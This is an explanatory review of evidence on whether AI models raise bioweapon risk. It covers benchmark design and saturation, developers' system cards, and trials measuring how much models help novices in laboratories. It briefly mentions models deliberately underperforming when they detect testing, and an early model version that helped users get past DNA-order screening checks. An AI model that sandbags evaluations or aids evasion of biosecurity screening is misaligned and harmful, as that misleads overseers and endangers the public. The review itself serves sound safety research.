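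Passing more tests of the same kind adds little evidence of danger. In the table, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. Ten passes would raise the chance from 10% to 48% if the tests were independent, but a model that knows enough biology to pass one will usually pass the rest.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) seems to make the opposite point, that success is the conclusive result, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much. But success is conclusive only about the ability that the test measures. It is unclear how far that ability carries over to other settings, and answering questions is very different from guiding an attack. Failure is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's best performance.

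### What WMDP and LAB-Bench ask

Two of the most widely used tests are WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark) and LAB-Bench. WMDP includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, which ask about hazardous knowledge in the style of a textbook. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) compares many of them to science-quiz questions. One likely reason is that WMDP was built for research on "unlearning", or training a model to lose hazardous knowledge.

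LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark from FutureHouse, tests models on ordinary research tasks: reading figures, working with DNA sequences, planning cloning experiments and finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. To take an invented example of the last task, a question could describe a routine DNA purification with the washing step missing and ask why the sample is full of salt.

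FutureHouse did not design LAB-Bench to measure dangerous abilities. Its staff also added the mistakes to published instructions, so these errors may not resemble the ones people make in the lab. Ho and Berg add that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct instructions.

Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative, because it targets practical know-how with viruses. In June 2025 it was the only one of the three tests that models had not largely saturated. Anthropic had called it saturated because its model outscored the experts, which Ho and Berg think was a mistake, since the record was only 43.8%.

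### What eight developers had published

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight developers had published about their tests for biological risk. Automatically marked questions were the most common type, making up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. On most of the public tests of this type, models scored below experts in early 2023 but had since clearly surpassed them. Ho and Berg found it hard to tell what this meant for risk, because the questions leave out many of the complications of real work.

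They also found that outsiders knew very little about the quality of the other tests. In one of Anthropic's tests, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic set its threshold for concern at five times the internet group's score. That group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether the scale went that high. Some secrecy is necessary here, but publishing the range of a marking scale would probably not help an attacker.

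Anthropic had still published more than the others, with ten tests for Claude Opus 4 compared with OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Third, they found that the tests did not resolve the objections of the most sceptical experts, who doubt that amateurs could do the physical work or get access to a suitable laboratory. Written questions can't show whether amateurs could do either.

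### Why Anthropic acted without proof of danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These were designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 was such a model, but it wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and called the step precautionary and provisional. The tests behind this decision included LAB-Bench, virology questions and trials with people, and are described in Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

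Ho and Berg judged the decision largely justified, even though they thought the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. These judgments are compatible because the tests covered a fair part of the work involved, models did well on them, and nobody had a harder test that Opus 4 had failed. So Anthropic could no longer say, as it had of its earlier models, that Opus 4 clearly fell short.

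In the invented example, a model that passes is about 22 times as likely to be dangerous as one that fails (12% against 0.6%). If the possible harm is the same in both cases, it makes sense to spend up to 22 times as much on precautions for the model that passes. Almost all of this difference comes from how much a fail lowers the estimated chance of danger, since a pass hardly changes it.

Much of the burden of precautions falls on biologists with harmless questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too many legitimate requests. The company kept the blocks on work that could serve both research and weapons, such as virology and toxicology.

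### From a right answer to real harm

To cause harm with a model's help, a person would have to get good advice from it, do the laboratory work, obtain materials and facilities, and have the time and the will to finish. A biology test measures only part of what getting good advice requires.

A model with a near-perfect score may be less useful to a novice, who may be unable to state a problem as clearly as the test's writers do. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes an exercise in which scientists on its own fellowship programme tried to plan an attack with the model's help. They needed their own expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful answers. Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Novices may not notice that they lack these skills. In a study by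 Scale AI, nearly 90% of them reported no meaningful barrier to getting sensitive information from models, but that doesn't show they could tell whether the information was right.

Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and usually learned by practice. Someone who has never used a pipette may measure the wrong volume or contaminate the sample. Ho and Berg reply that virologists don't treat physical skill as clearly more important than the other obstacles. Tacit knowledge also includes judgment, such as recognising why cells are dying, and the virology test covers some of that.

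Ho and Berg quote virologists who say that work on synthetic viruses needs well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Existing tests barely cover this obstacle. But many people already have access to such laboratories through their jobs.

No test of a model can measure how many people want to cause mass harm or how long they would keep trying. A trial with volunteers may underestimate what a determined person could achieve in a year, because the volunteers take part for only a few weeks.

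*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the sceptics' case. The researchers reviewed the published evidence and concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully add to the risk already posed by access to the internet. None of the studies they found comparing models with the internet reported a statistically significant benefit from models. They argue that getting information is typically an early step and that formidable barriers remain after it. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

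We can use invented numbers to illustrate how strong this argument is for different people. If someone must succeed at every step, and the steps are independent, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step.

| | Novice | Biologist from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the right information | 50% | 50% |
| Has the hands-on skill | 5% | 90% |
| Obtains materials and facilities | 10% | 80% |
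| Keeps going long enough | 20% | 20% |
| Overall chance | 0.05% | 7.2% |
| Overall chance with perfect information | 0.1% | 14.4% |

Perfect information doubles both chances, but it adds only 0.05 percentage points for the novice and 7.2 for the biologist. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for complete beginners. It is weaker for people who lack only knowledge, and weaker still if models help with several steps. A model that doubled the novice's chances at each of the first three steps would raise the overall chance eightfold, though only to 0.4%.

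The review's evidence also comes from older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and Peppin and colleagues note that the early studies did not rule out that later models would help more. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, took the opposite view of the models then available. The sceptics' point about the physical steps is less dated, because it doesn't depend on how much a model knows.

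SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* accepts that point but draws a different conclusion. In a cyberattack, a model can find a weakness and exploit it without leaving the computer, so it is fairly clear when a model has become dangerous. In biology, a person still has to do the physical work. SecureBio therefore expects the danger to grow gradually as models help with more of the process, with no single threshold that a test could detect.

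### How tests compare with other evidence

Because tests are such an indirect measure of risk, a reader might ask why researchers don't study people in real laboratories instead. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* answers this by ranking the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of evidence | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical arguments | Quick and cheap, and enough to get research started | They don't convince sceptics |
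| Tests of models | Cheap, comparable and repeatable results | Nobody knows well how scores relate to harm |
| Trials that compare people with and without AI | Direct evidence of uplift, the improvement that a model brings | They are slow and expensive, and a poor design can miss a real effect |
| Actual attacks or near misses | The strongest evidence | It comes too late, and AI's part in it may be hard to prove |

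A new benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on another model costs a fraction of that. A trial large enough to give a clear result costs millions. SecureBio thinks researchers might run one such trial a year, while developers release new models every few months. SecureBio compares tests of models to experiments on cells in drug development, which come between theory and trials on patients.

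SecureBio makes such tests, so it has an interest in defending them, but the argument about cost is hard to dispute. Researchers could record where people in a trial got stuck and the answers they got from the model, then check whether scores on benchmark questions about the same methods predict those failures. If they do, researchers could use a few expensive trials to interpret scores on many cheaper tests. Nobody has yet established such a link, and a trial with one model may not show which questions are predictive for the next model.

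How useful a failing score is depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing time and further training that testers use to get a model's best performance. Testers cannot detect poor elicitation from the scores alone. If it makes 10 of the 100 dangerous models in the first example fail instead of one, the chance that a failing model is dangerous rises from 0.6% to 5.3% (10 out of 190).

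A model can score below its real ability because it refuses to answer questions. In tests that SecureBio reported with its April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a test about human pathogens. If refusals counted as wrong answers, its score would be below 10%. On the questions it did answer, which may have been the less sensitive ones, it did better than GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7% overall. A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform.

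Wrongly concluding that a model is safe could contribute to a pandemic, which is far worse than the unnecessary precautions and frustration for biologists that a false alarm causes. SecureBio concludes that people will have to act on weaker evidence here than they would accept in a field such as drug approval.

### The case for much harder tests

Righetti (2024) argues in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that developers should also have tests that can show a model is dangerous. The essay describes an imaginary chief executive who presents results from a series of tests. The model does well in a biology olympiad, but critics object that anyone could have looked up the answers. It then matches doctoral students on questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search, but those still test only knowledge. The next test is fixing failed experiments. If the model passes that too,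 critics can say that a layperson wouldn't know what to ask.

There is always another reasonable objection, and the company never reaches a result that it agreed in advance would justify a disruptive step such as pausing development.

Righetti therefore proposes starting from the most convincing test imaginable and working backwards. Non-experts would each get $50,000, three months and a secure room equipped like a garage laboratory, and would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and the other half only the internet. They would have to find the method, buy the equipment and learn the skills themselves.

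A hard test has the opposite strengths to an easy one. Of the same 1,000 imaginary models, only 60 of the 100 dangerous ones pass the hard test, along with 18 of the 900 harmless ones.

| Chance that a model is dangerous | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 12% | 0.6% |
| Hard test | 77% | 4.3% |

Passing the hard test would justify expensive action. Failing it is much less reassuring than failing the easy one, because 40 dangerous models also fail it. A developer needs both kinds of test. One reader made a similar suggestion in reply to Righetti, proposing several levels of test for different levels of danger. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety, has also asked for tests that can "rule in" risks, noting that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached human level in two of five LAB-Bench categories.

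People could still disagree about what the results of an ideal trial meant. Righetti asks whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough or whether it would have to be 50%, and which virus participants should try to make. If both groups did well, AI would not be the cause, and safeguards on models would do little to lower the risk. The same reader also thought that a lack of basic laboratory skill offered little protection, having learned to use a pipette as a high-school intern. If so, a trial limited to complete beginners would leave out many of the relevant people.

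In 2024 Righetti warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing dangerous-capability test, and that decision-makers might still find the evidence too weak to act on. Models have largely reached that level on written tests. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test, although it got only 52% of the questions right. The response to such evidence has been better than Righetti feared, at least at Anthropic, which added safeguards without waiting for proof.

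### Which questions are still informative

A saturated test may still contain some useful questions. For example, a biology test might have 950 easy questions and 50 hard ones. An older model gets 99% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, for a total of 95.6%. A newer model does no better on the easy questions but gets 60% of the hard ones right, for a total of 97.1%. The newer model solves twice as many hard questions, but its total score is only 1.5 percentage points higher.

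Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND looked for this kind of change in real data in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. To find out what AI can newly do, they used item response theory to put tasks and models on one scale, and a scheme for interpreting what the tasks involve.

Researchers found that many tasks no longer provide any information. But harder tasks still distinguish between the models, and recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk.

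Models had already solved the easier tasks, so it makes sense that the gains came on the difficult ones. More importantly, the difficult tasks are also the ones thought to matter for risk. An average over all the tasks would hide most of that improvement, and someone who saw a flat score near the ceiling could wrongly conclude that the danger had stopped growing.

The link to risk is theoretical, however. Ellison and colleagues analysed benchmark results, which can show that models solve more of the hard tasks but not that this helps people achieve more in a laboratory. Scoring the hard tasks separately would at least restore some evidence for ruling out risk, because a model can still fail them.

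### What the newest system cards do with these tests

Developers publish a system card with each major model to report on its abilities and safeguards. The biology tests in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 do not include WMDP or LAB-Bench. For known weapons, Anthropic used three kinds of automated test, each with a score that it considers notable.

| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
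| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the expert average | 58% |
| Long virology planning, first task | Above 80% | 81% |
| Long virology planning, second task | Above 80% | 87% |
| Getting past the safety checks on DNA orders | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

The virology test is not saturated, since even the best model gets about four questions in ten wrong. But it can no longer rule out danger by Anthropic's standard, because OpenAI's o3 scored almost twice the expert average in 2025. A test can no longer rule out danger once models pass the chosen threshold, which can happen long before they reach the maximum score.

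Mythos 5.1 clearly failed only one test, on DNA orders, and that result gives little reassurance either. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a living system. The marking can reject valid approaches and accept designs that would not work.

Because the model does not clearly fail these tests, Anthropic treats it as if it had crossed the lower of its two thresholds, which concerns help with known weapons, and applies the matching safeguards. A higher score would therefore change little. *Section 2*, a summary of the risk chapter in an earlier Anthropic card, describes a February 2026 policy change that put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

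The open question is whether a model has crossed the higher threshold, at which it could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not, mainly because people working with it noticed that it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and often made mistakes that only an expert would catch. On a scale from 0 to 4, biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4.

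A multiple-choice test can't detect weaknesses like these, so relying on expert judgment makes sense, but it brings new problems. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but points out that the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. One automated test may also have given the model fewer resources than the human participants had. Anthropic reported no outside check of this part of its assessment.

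The same questions came up with Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the higher threshold, but asks what result would have put it above. Unless that is specified in advance, each new model can look like a small step from the last. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes publishing warning levels between the two thresholds, since Anthropic already adds safeguards in that range.

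OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) keeps one of the older tests, the LAB-Bench questions about faulty instructions, but makes it harder by removing the answer options. It also includes newer tests, such as predicting the effect of a change to a protein. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for "High" biological capability from those for "Critical", the level above. Both GPT-6.2 models have a High rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

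Some of OpenAI's newest tests have answers that no model could have found in its training data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the chance that the experiment will support the hypothesis. In another test, the model has to come up with new methods in computational biology, which are scored separately for accuracy and originality. Both tests are closer to research than a multiple-choice question is, though luck will have a large effect on the first test's score because it uses only 21 results. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory.

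Outside testers now also spend much of their effort on safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from earlier ones and no sudden jump in biology. Its most important finding was that an early version, tested with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused to help users get past the checks on DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

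## What happened when novices used these models in biology tasks?

A written test can't show how far a beginner would get in a laboratory with a model's help. In the summer of 2025, Righetti and Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a trial much like one Righetti had proposed the year before. It found that models helped beginners less than most experts had expected.

### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a trial with 153 novices, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet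 plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The developers' biology filters were off, so blocked questions are unlikely to explain the results.

The study had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Together they stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were a warm-up with pipettes and a measurement of RNA. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from decided whether it passed.

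| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |

The last row shows the main outcome measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed all three core tasks.

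The p-values are one-sided, so they count only differences in the models' favour. An ordinary two-sided test would roughly double the 0.059 for cell culture. With five tasks, at least one would produce a p-value of 0.059 or lower about a quarter of the time even if models had no effect on any of them.

Still, other results suggest that models helped with cell culture. The model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025).

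Hong and colleagues also split the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed each step except the last one in cloning. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because participants had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead.

### Why so few completions settle so little

One more completion would have brought the model group to 6.5%, almost level with the internet group's 6.6%, and two more would have put it ahead. Because the result depends on one or two people, it is compatible with very different effects of model access.

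The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the rate with models could be from under 2% to about 17%, so models might have made novices much less likely to complete the full sequence, or more than twice as likely.

The trial was too small to distinguish between these possibilities. The model group would have needed 13 completions for a significant result, given five in the internet group. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

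The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The trial rules out an effect that large. If models had brought the success rate to 40%, about 31 people in the group with models would have finished, but only four did.

The researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. It is above 1, even though fewer people finished with models than without, because the calculation also uses results from the tasks on which the model group did better.

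Borrowing information across tasks makes sense if models help about equally with every task, but it could mislead if they help with cell culture and hinder cloning. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the 1.4-fold estimate is weaker evidence than a planned one would be. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices a modest advantage on some tasks, but not a large one on the whole sequence.

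### Novices at a computer

The effect was much larger on tasks that people can do at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered the written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who could program, did the coding tasks. Some tasks took up to 13 hours.

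Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure is that novices became 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is a ratio of odds, which rose from one right answer for every 19 wrong to one for every five or so. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5, and this is the figure to compare with the 1.4 from the laboratory.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts outscored novices with models only on a test of molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%.

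The comparison with experts is less fair than it looks because novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while experts had 15 to 30. Most questions also had only two novice answers, from a pool of ten people, some of whom had experience testing language models.

Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that the task was based on. They suspect that models help most with finding the right source, and that providing the paper removed much of their advantage. Mistakes in the set-up also affected this task, so the explanation is only a guess.

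### Worse than the model alone

Novices using a model usually scored lower than the model did alone, even though they could have matched its score by copying its answers.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

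On the molecular biology test, novices got about half as many questions right as the best model did alone. Some presumably asked a weaker model or left out part of the question, and others probably got the right answer from the model and changed it. The test gives credit only for marking exactly the true statements, so changing a single correct mark is enough to lose the point.

Of the participants with models, 83% tried to check the models' answers, but novices often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models did better. Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, those with models averaged only about 45%, compared with 35% for those without.

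Humanity's Last Exam is the exception, since people with models clearly beat even the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended questions. Another possible explanation is that a few participants found some of its questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on the exam early. The result also covers only 18 questions.

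Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio, concludes that the risk depends heavily on how people use a model, as well as on the model's ability. A model's score can overstate what a novice will achieve with it today, but novices could achieve much more with the same model by learning to use it better.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported a much smaller trial before the Active Site results came out. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin, a standard exercise in biology. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1.

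| | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Even if o1 made no difference, its group would do at least this well on the second measure half the time. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, which made any difference between the groups harder to detect. Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary says the findings show ways AI can improve beginners' skills, but the results are only weak evidence for that.

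The observations are more useful than the scores. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but volunteers then complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that future trials should concentrate on recording such details instead of seeking statistical significance, because people vary widely and large trials are hard to run.

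### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
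|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists were furthest off, predicting that nearly a third of beginners would succeed with only a search engine, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work was to learn. But they expected models to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. So the superforecasters better predicted how hard the tasks were, but the virologists may have better predicted how much models would help. The groups are small, and the differences between them are not statistically significant.

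Before learning the result, the forecasters put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage at 0.3%. Afterward, they put it at 0.2%. By their median estimate, the risk would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without.

They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the model group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Those forecasts look low, given how often AI has beaten forecasts on benchmarks. No repeat appears to have come out by early December 2026, so nobody can check the 2026 forecast yet.

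### Why the two kinds of result differ

Part of the gap comes from how the studies scored participants. The computer study gave credit for each right answer, while the laboratory study's main measure gave credit only for passing all three long tasks, so any failure left a participant with no credit for earlier work. Models could help with many steps without changing the number of complete successes.

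Both studies also measured how well people could get help from the models. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using models, and those with access sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet 40% of them never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of sick-looking cells is an obvious thing to ask about. Using models more didn't clearly help, since neither the amount of text people exchanged with them nor the number of images predicted success in cell culture.

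Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models had helped.

Of the core tasks, novices did best at cell culture, whether or not they used models. This is evidence against the most familiar explanation for their difficulties, which is that lab work requires tacit knowledge that a video can show but text conveys badly, such as how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like. If that were the main obstacle, cell culture should have gone worst, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye.

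The model group did worse than the internet group only on cloning, where participants first had to work out which pieces of DNA and materials they needed. Hong and colleagues found that models frequently gave them wrong sequences and materials. The model group submitted its first requests sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to get them right.

SecureBio and RAND have since reviewed participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports that the models often gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The trial's result may therefore not hold for better models, which could avoid errors such as recommending the wrong DNA, even though they can't supply manual skill.

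### Is the result out of date?

Participants started with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the second half of the trial. Newer models score higher on the Virology Capabilities Test. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models also give more accurate advice on the trial's own problems. A 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones.

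This is a good reason not to use the 2025 result to estimate how much models can help novices now. Novices might still fail today, because they would have to ask the right question, recognise the answer and carry it out.

Eight weeks may also have been too short. The model group had got further on most steps by the end, and with more time it might have turned that lead into completed tasks. The internet group might equally have caught up.

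Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be in real life. The organisers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, simplified the cloning task, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. Participants also worked on harmless material, and the virus they made is generally simpler to produce than influenza.

Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. People with some training can get more out of a model, so it may become dangerous in their hands long before it helps a novice. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees. If developers wait for trials with novices to show an effect, they may learn of the danger too late.

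Beginners, however, far outnumber trained biologists. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass harm, a country of 300 million would contain about 300 such people, but a group of 200,000 trained biologists would probably contain none. Which group adds more to the risk depends on how much a model improves each group's chances, and the two laboratory trials can't settle this because neither included anyone with training.

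A trial with experts would be harder to run because experts differ from one another more than novices do. They might range from a new postdoctoral researcher to a professor with 20 years in virology. One solution is to have each expert do one task with a model and a similar task without it, then compare the two results. Half would start with the model, so that practice didn't favour either condition.

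### Can test scores predict uplift?

Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, draws lessons from it in an essay for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. One is that large trials don't fit developers' release schedules. Setting up and running this one took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was under way. A company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

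Righetti thinks the main barrier to running more trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially people to organise them, rather than cost. METR says the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing a second model at the same time adds relatively little.

The proposal is to run a large trial about every six months and use it to find out which cheap tests researchers can trust between trials. Each trial would include several models, and researchers would compare how far people got using each model against that model's scores on various tests. In this invented example, the trial measures how many novices complete one difficult step.

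| Model | Novices who complete the step | Score on test X | Score on test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 96% | 30% |
| B | 45% | 95% | 42% |
| C | 55% | 96% | 60% |
| D | 60% | 97% | 71% |

Test X is saturated. All four models score about the same on it, so it can't predict which will help people more. Scores on test Y rise by about two points for every one-point rise in the novices' success rate in the trial. If a new model scores 80% on test Y, the best guess is that about 64% of novices would complete the step with its help.

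Real data would be much messier. With 77 people using each model, chance would typically move the gap between two success rates by about eight points, so the trial could not reliably tell A from B. Four models are also very few for finding a pattern, and among dozens of tests, some would match the ranking by luck. If developers then trained their models to do well on test Y, scores on it could rise even if no more novices succeeded.

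Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest building new tests from the trials. Researchers would find the points where a model helped or misled someone, recreate each situation in text, sound or video, and test later models on it. A participant's confused question about which DNA fragments to order is a more realistic test item than one a virologist wrote in technical language. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is a step in this direction because it lets researchers compare old and new models on problems that stopped real people.

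Tests are also becoming more like lab work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces BioBasicsBench, in which models interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks involving failed experiments and ambiguous images. Such a test could be a good predictor of uplift, but only a trial can show whether it is.

Under the plan, Righetti also accepts some risk between trials. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its scores suggested, the developer can tighten the safeguards as long as the model runs only on the developer's own computers. The developer can't do that once people have downloaded the model, so for openly released models the evidence would have to come before release.
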